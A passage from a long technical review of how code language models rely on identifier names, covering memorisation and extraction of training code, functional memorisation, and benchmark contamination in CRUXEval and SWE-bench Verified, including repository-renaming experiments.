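Differences between such scores act like logarithms of odds, so counting only 40 per cent of a name's score reduces 200-to-1 evidence from the name to about 8 to 1. In the earlier example of a sum function called `largest`, 20-to-1 evidence from the body would then outweigh the name.

Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on code in which they had replaced names with random ones from the same dataset. Adding CREAM to CodeBERT raised the average score for suggesting function names in six languages from 17.9 to 26.1 on renamed code, while the score on original code fell from 40.8 to 40.5. Accuracy in finding defects rose from 57.2 to 62.0 per cent on renamed code and from 63.5 to 64.1 per cent on original code.

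Most of the improvement may come from the training rather than the subtraction. On PHP, CodeBERT alone scored 23.4 on renamed code, compared with 31.3 with CREAM's training but no subtraction (α = 0) and 35.8 with the full method. The direct influence of names is also partly useful. As α increased, scores on renamed code kept rising, but scores on original code peaked at an α of around 0.6 and then fell. Gao and colleagues chose values of α that did not lower scores on original code too much, which helps explain why the reported drop there is so small.

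*Names Don't Matter* (2026) argues that neither extra training data nor prompting can fully stop models from relying on names. A standard language model learns a separate representation for each token, so `best` and `var1` remain different inputs. The paper therefore calls for models that are guaranteed by design to treat interchangeable names the same way. The experiments above show that training can reduce the reliance on names, although it cannot provide that guarantee. A strict guarantee would prevent a model from using good names as clues.

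Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones, is a less drastic approach. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards models for stating the correct values of a program's variables after each block of code. Once a model gets a value wrong, it receives no reward for the later blocks. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024) trained this way averaged 82.6 per cent on three tests of output prediction, compared with 79.2 per cent for the best earlier training method. *SemRep* (2026) instead rewards models for rewriting a program without changing its behaviour. Both rewards encourage models to attend to what code does, but better scores on ordinary programs don't establish that a model has become less sensitive to names.

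### Costs and model size

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) warns that training on altered code can make models worse at ordinary code. The Face/Off trial shows this effect most clearly: fine-tuning only on neutral names lowered scores on original names by 5 to 8 per cent. When half of the training examples kept their names, scores fell by at most 4 per cent. Studies by He and colleagues and by Paul and colleagues also kept original code in the training data, and mostly found gains. The decline therefore seems to come from removing useful names rather than from adding renamed code. However, the mixed data gave little protection against misleading names.

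The Face/Off result supports the view that training data cause at least part of name reliance, since changing the data changed how much misleading names hurt performance. But it is weak evidence of how large models would turn out with different pretraining. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the fine-tuning may have been too brief to undo what it had learned about names. ObscuraCoder changed the pretraining itself, but its largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and its tests did not separate the effect of misleading names from general programming ability.

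## What code models memorise from their training data

Training teaches a model what names usually mean, but the model can also memorise particular programs, and a familiar name may trigger that memory. The simplest kind is verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a training text exactly or almost exactly. To test for it, researchers give the model only the first part of a passage from the training data, called the prefix. The model continues by greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step. If its output matches the rest of the passage, the passage counts as extractable. In a typical test, the prefix is 100 tokens long and researchers check the next 50, which is a few lines of code. Some researchers also accept near matches, often measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of tokens two texts share.

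These tests require access to the training data, or at least a good guess at what was in it. Most of the results therefore come from open models and provide little direct evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### How much code researchers have extracted

In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) ran an early test of this kind. They took passages from Python files that had at least five copies on GitHub, and kept 1,000 whose last 50 tokens CodeGen-2B-Mono, a Salesforce model from 2022, could reproduce from the 100 tokens before them. They then gave various models only 50 tokens of context, which made the task harder.

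The largest model, CodeGen-16B-Mono, reproduced 47.1 per cent of the endings. The 2B model reproduced 30.3 per cent with the shorter prompt, and the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, reproduced 10.1 per cent. The 16B model reproduced 93 per cent of the passages that the smallest one did, so larger models seem to memorise most of the code that smaller ones do, as well as additional code. The test used only passages that a closely related model had already reproduced, so the 47.1 per cent figure does not measure the share of its training data that the 16B model had memorised.

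In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2, a family of open models from 2024, on 1,000 passages of Java from its training data. Each passage had more than three duplicates in that data, and they did not select passages by whether a model could reproduce them. Given a prefix of 100 tokens, the 15B model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 45.5 per cent of cases and the 3B model in 38.9 per cent. With a prefix of 250 tokens, the rates rose to 54.9 and 48.3 per cent.

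Two of the researchers sorted the passages by content and agreed on 899 of them. This table shows how many of those the models reproduced from 100 tokens.

| Content | Passages | StarCoder2-3B | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other data | 164 | 76% | 81% |
| Licences | 124 | 69% | 76% |
| Ordinary code | 388 | 30% | 35% |
| Documentation | 173 | 18% | 30% |
| Tests | 50 | 6% | 8% |

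Licences and data were more than twice as easy to recover as ordinary code. Programmers paste the same licence text at the top of many files, so it appears very often in the training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, who also found high recovery rates for data, suggest that a list of values follows few general rules, so a model may have to memorise it to predict it.

Further training made the original data harder to extract. After Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned the 15B model on 20,000 other Java files, it reproduced 15.5 per cent of the passages, down from 45.5 per cent. Fine-tuning may have erased the passages that the model no longer reproduces, or the model may still store some of them but now assign higher probability to other continuations.

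Researchers can also extract memorised code without prompting a model with a passage from its training data. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter Python model from 2021, generate 20,000 texts from scratch. They searched the training data for exact matches of at least six lines and found 40,125 distinct ones. Across the generation methods they tested, about 57 per cent of the model's outputs contained memorised material, compared with 43 per cent for a 110-million-parameter version.

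Much of the memorised output was licence text and import statements. When Yang and colleagues instead prompted the model with the first lines of functions from files outside its training data, it produced more memorised program logic. In samples of 381 memorised snippets, the number with method calls rose from 25 to 60, and the number with error handling from 9 to 32. A function's first line contains its name and those of its parameters, but it also leads the model to write a function body rather than a licence. So the increase doesn't show that the names caused the model to reproduce memorised code.

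### Copied code

The StarCoder2 test used only passages with several copies because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Public code contains many copies. *DéjàVu* (Lopes and colleagues, 2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are copies of whole projects made with GitHub's copying function. The counts below come from *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023), a thesis by one of the study's co-authors. The last column treats files that are at least 80 per cent similar as one.

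| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct files | Distinct, ignoring near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 | 60% | 30% |
| C++ | 61.6 | 27% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 | 29% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 | 6% | 3% |

Only about 85 million of the 428 million files were distinct. Most of the copying happened because programmers put whole libraries into their projects and popular frameworks generate the same starting files for everyone. Folders of downloaded libraries held about 70 per cent of all JavaScript files, although only 6 per cent of JavaScript projects included such a folder. The most common file was an empty one, with 2.2 million copies.

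Developers of language models usually remove duplicate files before training, but this leaves in passages that are repeated across different files. CodeParrot's developers removed exact duplicates, and the model still memorised thousands of snippets.

Salerno and colleagues measured the effect of repetition more directly by counting copies in their fine-tuning data. They tested StarCoder2 before and after three passes through that data, giving it a 100-token prefix each time. The table shows the percentage of passages it reproduced exactly.

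| Copies in the fine-tuning data | 3B, before | 3B, after | 15B, before | 15B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 45.1 | 12.7 | 54.4 |
| More than 3 | 26.3 | 63.1 | 30.0 | 60.9 |

A passage that occurred once was rarely extractable, while one with three copies was extractable about half the time. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a general training corpus, though at much lower rates. OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, correctly continued 0.2 per cent of passages that occurred once in its training data, 0.9 per cent of those that occurred two to nine times, and 2.8 per cent of those that occurred ten times or more. These low rates are another reason not to read 45.5 per cent as the share of all training code that StarCoder2 could reproduce.

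Duplicates cause a second problem when copies of the same file end up in both the training data and the test data. The model then scores well on code it has already seen. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, describes the effect with a simple formula:

measured score = (1 − d) × score on distinct files + d × score on extra copies

Here d is the share of files that are extra copies. Suppose a test set has ten files, two of them extra copies, so that d = 0.2, and a model scores 50 per cent on the distinct files and 100 per cent on the extra copies. Its measured score is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 per cent. In ten collections used to train and test code models, d ranged from 4.7 to 68.7 per cent, even though the collections' creators had already tried to remove exact copies.

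Allamanis then kept the training data the same and tested several models, all from 2018 or earlier, with and without the test files that had near-copies in that data.

| Task and model | Without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, small neural model | 49.1 | 55.1 |
| Next token if it is an identifier, same model | 8.6 | 17.7 |
| Next token if it is an identifier, PHOG | 48.9 | 61.4 |
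| Names of variables, JsNice | 34.4 | 55.0 |
| Names of functions, code2vec | 44.7 | 51.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for code2vec, whose score combines the share of its suggested words that were right with the share of the right words that it suggested. The small neural model's accuracy rose by about an eighth for all tokens but doubled for identifiers. Allamanis attributes this to most names being rare, so that a model is unlikely to guess them unless it has seen the file or a near-copy. The effect also grew when he gave the model more capacity, presumably because it used some of the extra capacity to memorise duplicates.

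Names also matter for finding duplicates. Allamanis's detector treats two files as near-copies if they share most of their identifiers and literals, so it would miss a copied file in which someone had renamed all the identifiers.

### Memory or a predictable answer

A match between a model's output and its training data does not prove that the model memorised the code. After the line `public String getName() {`, nearly any Java programmer would write `return name;`, and a model can learn to do the same from thousands of other classes. Human-written code is so predictable that a model's output will sometimes match code it has never seen.

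The "before" columns in the fine-tuning table show how large this effect can be. Salerno and colleagues chose files from projects whose licences excluded them from StarCoder2's training data, and checked for near-duplicates. The 15B model still completed 30 per cent of the most repeated passages before fine-tuning. Most of these passages were probably licence text. In the set with three copies, the 3B model completed 120 of the 917 categorised passages, and 107 of those were licence text. It had presumably memorised the same licences from other files.

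*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses an extreme case to show why tests of memorisation need a comparison with texts that were not in the training data. The prompt already contained the text that OLMo 2 32B Instruct (2025) was meant to produce, so the model only had to copy it. It reproduced 70.1 per cent of 3,000 texts from its training data and 70.6 per cent of 3,000 texts that were not in it. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence that the model had memorised most of the texts.

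Counterfactual memorisation builds this comparison into the definition. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that had a text in their training data with models that did not:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′]

In this formula, x is the text, S is a random selection from the available training data that includes x, and S′ is one that excludes it. A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well a model does on x, for example the share of x's tokens it predicts correctly. E is the average over many selections and training runs.

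Suppose models trained on a certain function predict 90 per cent of its tokens on average, and models trained without it predict 40 per cent. The function's counterfactual memorisation is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. For the body of `getName`, the two averages might be 0.99 and 0.98, a difference of 0.01. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the rule that only a large difference counts as memorisation, since a large difference shows that the model did well because it had seen the text.

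This definition can give copied code a low score even when the model can reproduce it. If a licence occurs in 10,000 files and the researchers remove only one of them, the model will reproduce the licence just as well as before, so the score for that file will be close to zero. To measure memorisation of the licence itself, they would have to remove all the copies.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the averages by training many models on random selections of the data and then, for each text, separating the models trained on it from the rest. This takes far too much compute for large models, so extraction studies usually compare only two models, a target that was trained on the text and a reference that is as similar as possible but was not. They count a text as memorised if the target reproduces it and the reference does not.

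### Memorising what a function does

Comparing texts can also miss memorised code. A model might reproduce the logic of a training function but use other variable names, or a different arrangement of the same steps. The following two functions, invented for illustration, return the same fee for any city name:

```python
def delivery_fee(city):
    if city == "Bergen":
        return 79
    if city == "Oslo":
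        return 49
    return 99
```

```python
def delivery_fee(city):
    fees = {"Oslo": 49, "Bergen": 79}
    return fees.get(city, 99)
```

If a model had seen only the first version and wrote the second, a text comparison would show little overlap, even though the model could hardly have guessed the three fees. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional memorisation and measures it by running the code.

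They studied four open models: the 32B and 7B versions of OLMo 3 (2025), StarCoder 15B (2023) and CrystalCoder 7B (2023). The reference for each was an earlier stage of the same model. For OLMo 3, for example, the reference was the model at the end of its main pretraining, and the target was the same model after further training on selected data. The functions came from the data used in that later stage and were in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go for OLMo 3, but only in Python for the other two models.

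The prompt consisted of the function's signature, which is the line with its name and parameters, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. Meeus and colleagues left out the description of what the function does. Both models wrote a body by greedy decoding. A function counted as functionally memorised if three conditions held:

1. The target model's version behaved like the original on at least 80 per cent of the test inputs.
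2. Its text was not a near copy of the original, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
3. The reference model's version behaved like the original on fewer than 80 per cent of the inputs.

Functions from real projects are difficult to run because most of them need other code, files or network services. Meeus and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to do this, mainly Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. For each function, an agent built stand-ins for the missing parts, designed ten different inputs and ran all three versions on them. It then compared all their externally visible behaviour, including returned values, error messages, changed objects and written files. A result counted only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, and if those inputs together executed 80 per cent of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes. The agents reached a usable result for about 90 per cent of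 functions and took an average of two minutes per function for Python and five for Rust.

The larger OLMo 3 model had functionally memorised 1.0 to 3.4 per cent of the functions, the smaller one 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and StarCoder and CrystalCoder 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. By the same kind of comparison between target and reference, the models had memorised 0.3 to 1.0 per cent nearly verbatim.

One of the functions, much like `delivery_fee`, contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a version with a completely different structure and a BLEU score of only 0.26, but it matched the original on 80 per cent of the inputs. The reference model's version matched on none.

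The two kinds of memorisation overlapped little. Text comparison missed 92.2 per cent of the functions that the execution test flagged for OLMo 3 32B, and 66.9 per cent of the functions with very similar text did not behave like the original. A model can reproduce most of a function's text and still get a condition or a value wrong.

These rates apply only to distinctive code. Meeus and colleagues wanted functions whose owners might object to seeing them reproduced, so they had a language model select those with distinctive logic, such as a company's pricing rules. It kept only 7 to 10 per cent of the functions, rejecting textbook algorithms, exercises and standard training code for machine learning. The rate among the rejected functions could be higher, because common code has more copies, or lower, because a reference model is more likely to reproduce common code, which would then not count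 as counterfactually memorised.

The reference models were also imperfect comparisons. The target models had seen much other code besides the functions being tested, so some of their successes may reflect better programming skill rather than memorisation. This explanation is weak for a function full of arbitrary values, which skill could not reveal, but stronger for one whose logic follows from its name. The test may also have missed some memorised functions. Some of OLMo 3's functions had already occurred in its main pretraining, so the reference model may have memorised them too, in which case the test would leave them out.

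Running every function is slow, so Meeus and colleagues tried faster substitutes on Python functions. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the non-matching functions, the best text measures found under 30 per cent of the matching ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), asked to judge whether two functions do the same thing, found 68 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of the functions matched, so a little over 40 per cent of those Claude flagged would still be false matches.

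### Copies that share meaning but not wording

Meeus and colleagues also looked for similar functions elsewhere in the training data. They distinguished textual near-copies from semantic ones, which an embedding model rates as similar despite their different wording. This table shows the average number of each for Python functions and OLMo 3 32B.

| What the model wrote | Textual near-copies | Semantic near-copies |
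|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Different text with the same behaviour | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Textual copies predicted similar text better than semantic copies did, while semantic copies better predicted similar behaviour. This held in all five languages. A model trained on many versions of a rule may learn the rule itself rather than one way of writing it.

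However, this comparison used only the target model's output, so it included functions that the reference model could also write. A model can also predict code more easily when it resembles many other examples, without remembering any particular one. The results are consistent with semantic copies causing functional memorisation, but they don't establish it.

If they do cause it, removing files with similar text would not be enough to prevent it. Meeus and colleagues suggest semantic deduplication, which removes items with similar meaning even if their wording differs, but they did not train a model on data cleaned this way. They did try to suppress memorised functions after training, and every method made the model somewhat worse at other tasks. The best compromise was to train the model to prefer rewritten functions with the same behaviour.

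### Names in the prompt

The prompts in these experiments contained the original names. In the StarCoder2 test, the names were among the 100 to 250 tokens of original code before the missing part. In the functional test, the prompt included the function's name, its parameters and often the names of nearby classes and functions. These could all have helped the model recall the code that followed. Longer prompts raised extraction rates, but the extra tokens included every kind of code, so the effect of names remains unknown.

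The functional results show that a model can retain more than an exact sequence of tokens, because it can reproduce a function's logic with different names for the variables inside. It might therefore still recall some memorised code when the names in the prompt change.

No published study seems to have renamed the identifiers in such a prompt and measured extraction again. An exact text match would be the wrong measure. If the prompt called the parameter `var0` instead of `city`, a model that had memorised the function perfectly would have to write `var0` in the body too, so its output would no longer match the training text. Researchers would need to restore the original names before comparing, or run the code as Meeus and colleagues did. They would also need to rename the identifiers in the reference model's prompt, because a neutral name removes information about the function's purpose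 from both models. If renaming hurt only the target model's ability to reproduce the fees in `delivery_fee`, that would be good evidence that the original name had helped it reproduce them from memorised data.

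## When familiar names call up a memorised benchmark or repository

Most renaming experiments use public code, which the models may have seen in training. Scores may therefore drop after renaming because the new names no longer trigger recall of a memorised answer, an explanation called the retrieval-cue hypothesis.

Recalling memorised code matters most for benchmarks, because a model's training data may contain benchmark problems or their answers, a problem known as contamination. If familiar names trigger recall of those answers, the model's score on the published version overstates how well it would do on other code.

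The hypothesis predicts that renaming hurts on material the model saw in training and not on new material. If names also serve as ordinary clues, renaming will hurt a little everywhere, and the part due to memory is the difference:

memory effect = loss from renaming familiar code − loss from renaming new code

Suppose renaming lowers a model's score from 90 to 70 on familiar programs and from 60 to 55 on new ones. The memory effect is then 20 − 5 = 15 points. This method resembles counterfactual memorisation, but it compares two sets of programs instead of two models. The two sets must therefore be alike except in whether the model has seen them, which is hard to arrange.

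A model may also have memorised a whole test item, including the prompt's wording, the program and its input, so that any change disrupts recall, not just a change to the names. This table shows what each of the three explanations predicts on its own, though a real model may combine them.

| Change | Names as clues to behaviour | Names as retrieval cues | Memory of whole items |
|---|---|---|---|
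| Rename familiar code | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Rename new code | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| Give familiar code a new input | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Rewrite the syntax of familiar code, keep its names | No loss | No loss | Loss |

The first row, which is what most renaming experiments measure, cannot tell the explanations apart.

### Answers to the old input

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues tested directly for memorised answers. They had GPT-4o write new inputs for the programs in their execution-prediction test so that the correct output differed from the published one. Suppose a benchmark contains the function `largest` with the input [3, 8, 5] and the output 8. If the new input is [4, 2, 6], the correct answer is 6, and a model that still answers 8 may be repeating what it saw in training. Le and colleagues removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true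 or false, because a wrong answer could easily match the old one by chance.

The table shows for how many contest solutions each model gave the old output, out of at most 96.

| Model | Original names | Look-alike names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect almost disappeared on the ClassEval classes, where DeepSeek V3 gave the old output twice with the original names and never after renaming.

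These results fit the hypothesis, since the old answers became rarer when the names changed. The counts are small, so Llama 4 Maverick's drop from 9 to 3 could be due to chance, though GPT-4o's drop from 13 to 2 is hard to explain that way. A model can also produce the old output by mistake if the new input closely resembles the old one. A comparison with programs written after the models' training would have shown how often this happens.

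Even if all these answers came from memory, they don't explain why the models lost accuracy after renaming. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's old answers but hardly lowered its accuracy on the original inputs. Look-alike names removed fewer old answers but lowered that accuracy far more. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on contest code, yet look-alike names still made it less accurate. The models seem to have recalled some answers, but recall doesn't seem to be the main reason they lost accuracy.

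### Changing one thing at a time in CRUXEval

CRUXEval is a public benchmark that tests how well models predict the execution of short Python functions. Every function is named `f`, so only the names inside it carry information. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr changed the names, syntax, inputs and prompt separately, so their results can be used to compare all three explanations.

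They drew the new names from 50 large Python projects, picking common names more often. The names were therefore familiar but out of place, and closer to misleading than neutral. The syntax changes included swapping operands, turning `for` loops into `while` loops and inserting code that never runs. They made the new inputs by altering the original in ten different ways, such as changing a value in a list. In the changed prompt, they told the model to track types carefully and report any error the program would raise.

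| What changed | GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Names | 93.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Syntax | 87.9 | 76.4 | 95.8 |
| Input | 96.6 | 79.6 | 99.4 |
| Prompt | 97.1 | 76.2 | 99.4 |
| Prompt and input | 96.9 | 76.0 | 99.3 |

The figures are percentages of correct predictions. The last three rows cover only the 684 programs that had ten usable new inputs, but the models' scores on the unchanged versions of these programs were almost the same as in the first row.

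GPT-5.2 lost 23 points after renaming, but reliance on names is unlikely to be the main cause. The model lost about as much when the syntax changed and the names stayed the same, and nearly as much when only the input changed. It also lost 23 points when given a changed prompt, on the same programs and inputs that it had otherwise predicted almost perfectly.

The last two rows are the most informative. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 did about 20 points better on the published inputs than on new ones. With the changed prompt, this advantage vanished, as we would expect if the model had memorised whole items and the changed prompt no longer triggered recall. The changed prompt also led GPT-5.2 to predict exceptions that did not occur, but Spiess and colleagues found this in about 4 per cent of the cases it had previously got right, which is far too few to explain the whole drop.

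How much the models reasoned before answering affects the interpretation. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default API settings and don't report the reasoning level. By default, GPT-5.2 probably answered without reasoning first, while the other two models probably did reason. If so, GPT-5.2 may have been able to score about 76 per cent without working through the program, and recall would account for the rest of its 99 per cent. This would also explain why the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano did so much better on the altered items. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it less prone to overfitting, but they did not test this.

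Gemini 3 Pro's steady scores don't rule out that it had memorised the benchmark. A model that can work out nearly all the answers would score just as well without recalling them.

GPT-5 Nano shows the opposite pattern to GPT-5.2. Its score barely fell with new inputs but dropped 3.3 points with new names. Memorised outputs can't explain that drop, so the new names probably made the code harder to follow, as they did in many of the other execution tests. Syntax changes lowered its score even more, though some of them also made the programs longer.

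Spiess and colleagues leave combining renaming with new inputs to later work. That test would show whether GPT-5.2 still relies on names when it can't recall the answer. If renaming lowered its score only slightly on new inputs, most of the 23 points it lost on the published items would reflect memorisation. They could also have counted how many of its wrong answers to new inputs matched the old outputs, as Le and colleagues did.

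### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

The risk of recall is especially high in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from the issue trackers of popular open-source Python projects such as Django, a framework for building websites. The model works as an agent that receives a description of the problem and a copy of the project's repository, the folder with all its code. It can search and edit files and run commands, and tests then check its changes. The original bug reports, the repositories and the programmers' fixes, called reference patches, have been public for years.

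According to *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination. Anthropic screened the benchmark for signs of memorisation before it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and left the flagged problems out of its headline results.

Chen and colleagues tested what models could recall about a problem before being shown any code. They gave a model the problem's identification number and a small part of its description, then revealed the rest in steps. After each step, human experts checked whether the model had produced details not yet in the prompt, such as the right file, the logic of the fix or lines from the patch. For each model, they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65 per cent of the problems, and recall of the patch or its tests in more than 18 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence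 of memorised answers, because a model trained on a lot of Django code might name the right file from part of a bug report without having seen the fix.

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine of the problems five times each, in separate sessions, given only the issue text. For each of two Django problems, the model wrote an identical patch every time, without any explanation or analysis. One of these patches matched the reference patch exactly and the other almost exactly. For six other problems, the model explained its reasoning and its solutions varied.

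A patch has to quote or locate the existing code around the change. Both Django patches fitted the real files, which the model had not seen in those sessions, so it must have remembered at least some of that code. Identical answers alone would not show this, because a problem might have one obvious fix or the issue might already describe it. The sample is tiny, and Song chose one of the three groups of problems because others had already reported signs of memorisation in that group, so the results show that such recall occurs but not how common it is.

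Models also retain a good deal of information about these projects apart from the fixes. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 528 questions that could be answered from the code of ten SWE-bench repositories, such as where a project handles a certain task or why it uses a particular design. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 44 and 56 out of 100 with no access to the repositories, and between 77 and 89 when they could read the code without its comments and documentation.

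Some of the points earned without access must come from general programming knowledge and from clues in the questions. Zhang and colleagues did not include obscure or private projects, which would have shown how many points came from these sources. They also kept all the names, and suggest replacing them in a later experiment. Still, the scores make it plausible that an agent starts work on a familiar project with some knowledge of where things are. A name might then help it recall the project's layout even if it has never memorised the fix.

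### Disguising a whole repository

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents depend on such knowledge by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Their framework, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change:

1. It rewords the description of the problem while keeping its meaning.
2. It renames the project's own files, modules, classes, functions and module-level variables.
3. It changes the order of functions and classes within files.
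4. It rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

The renaming works through a translator between the agent and the real repository. The translator splits names into words and replaces each word consistently throughout the project. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`, and other names that contain `Query` would then contain `Ledger`. The agent sees only the new names in both the problem description and the code. The translator restores the original names in the agent's commands before running them. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.

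For the other code changes, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that working features still worked and the bug remained. People also checked 100 examples of each kind of change. The table shows the percentage of problems the agents solved.

| Model | Original | Reworded problem | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
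| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on three models, and renaming reduced performance the most in all three. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accounted for nearly all of the combined loss. But renaming was also by far the largest change. It covered the entire project, while reordering and rewriting affected only files or passages that the reference patch touches. The table therefore doesn't show that names matter more than code order or style when the changes are equally extensive.

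Rewording the problem had almost no effect. If the exact text of the bug report triggered recall of a memorised fix, we would expect a larger loss. By contrast, a new prompt alone removed GPT-5.2's advantage on CRUXEval.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest loss, 14.4 points, but its result isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of leakage. The retrieval-cue hypothesis predicts a large loss on such problems, but the model may instead be more sensitive to renaming in general. Testing it on the remaining 200 problems would have helped decide between these explanations.

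The disguise also made the agents take more actions. With all four changes, the average per problem rose from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1 and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen and colleagues broke down the extra actions by type for two of the models and found that over 80 per cent involved finding and examining code rather than editing or testing it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which searched the most, also lost the smallest share of its original score.

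One Django problem shows where the extra work comes from. Django automatically creates methods with names like `get_status_display`, and a bug made these overwrite methods a programmer had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for this name pattern in the folder `django/db/models`, found the relevant line immediately and finished after 37 actions. In the disguised version, the folder had become part of `storage_engine/object_models`, and the methods had names like `render_status_label`. The agent listed folders, searched source and test files for anything related to displaying, and read configuration files. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

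Familiarity with Django probably helped the agent choose the right folder in the original version. But the new names would also have made the search harder for an agent that had never seen Django. `LedgerSuite` is misleading as well as unfamiliar, because it suggests accounting rather than database queries. An agent that looks for code about queries or display will miss files that use other words for these things. Renaming can therefore lower scores and lengthen searches even when the agent hasn't memorised the repository.

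A smaller experiment, in which Chen and colleagues asked models questions about three other open-source projects, supports the same conclusion. Renaming alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.5, but the model took 41 per cent more actions.

### Tasks newer than the model

To separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems that appeared after the model's release. The agent solved 17.27 per cent of them both in the original repositories and with all four changes. They conclude that the changes do not make problems harder to solve, and that the losses on SWE-bench Verified come from removing familiar cues.

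The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. A score of 17.27 per cent is 19 problems solved out of 110. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's score fell from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent, a loss of about a quarter. A quarter of 19 is four or five problems, and two runs of the same agent could easily differ by that many. The test does make it less likely that the disguise removes a fixed number of percentage points, because a loss of 11.2 points would have meant 12 fewer solved problems, leaving only 7.

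The number of actions is better evidence that familiarity plays a role. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by only 8 per cent on the newer problems, from 15.8 to 17.1, compared with 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The amount of text it read rose by 22 per cent on the newer problems and 255 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. If the strange names were the only obstacle, they should have lengthened the search by similar amounts in both sets. Chen and colleagues add that the extra work on the newer problems was greater in well-known, long-established repositories, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

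However, the two sets differ in more than age. They come from different collections of projects, and the relevant code may be easier to find in some projects than in others. The agent also failed on most of the newer problems even without the disguise, so it may have stopped searching before the names could make much difference.

A new problem can also come from an old repository. If names help a model recall how Django is organised, they should help just as much with a bug reported last month. The test on newer problems therefore mainly checks whether the model had memorised the fixes, and much less whether it knew the projects. A stronger test would add new projects and use a model that can solve more of the problems. It would also replace the original names with equally suitable ones, so that the agent loses the familiar names without receiving misleading ones.

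### Comparing solutions with the reference code

Another way to look for recall is to compare an agent's solution with the original programmers' code. Raghavendra and colleagues did this for SWE Atlas, a benchmark with new tasks based on 18 open-source projects. Some tasks require an agent to reorganise existing code or write tests, and their reference solutions are public.

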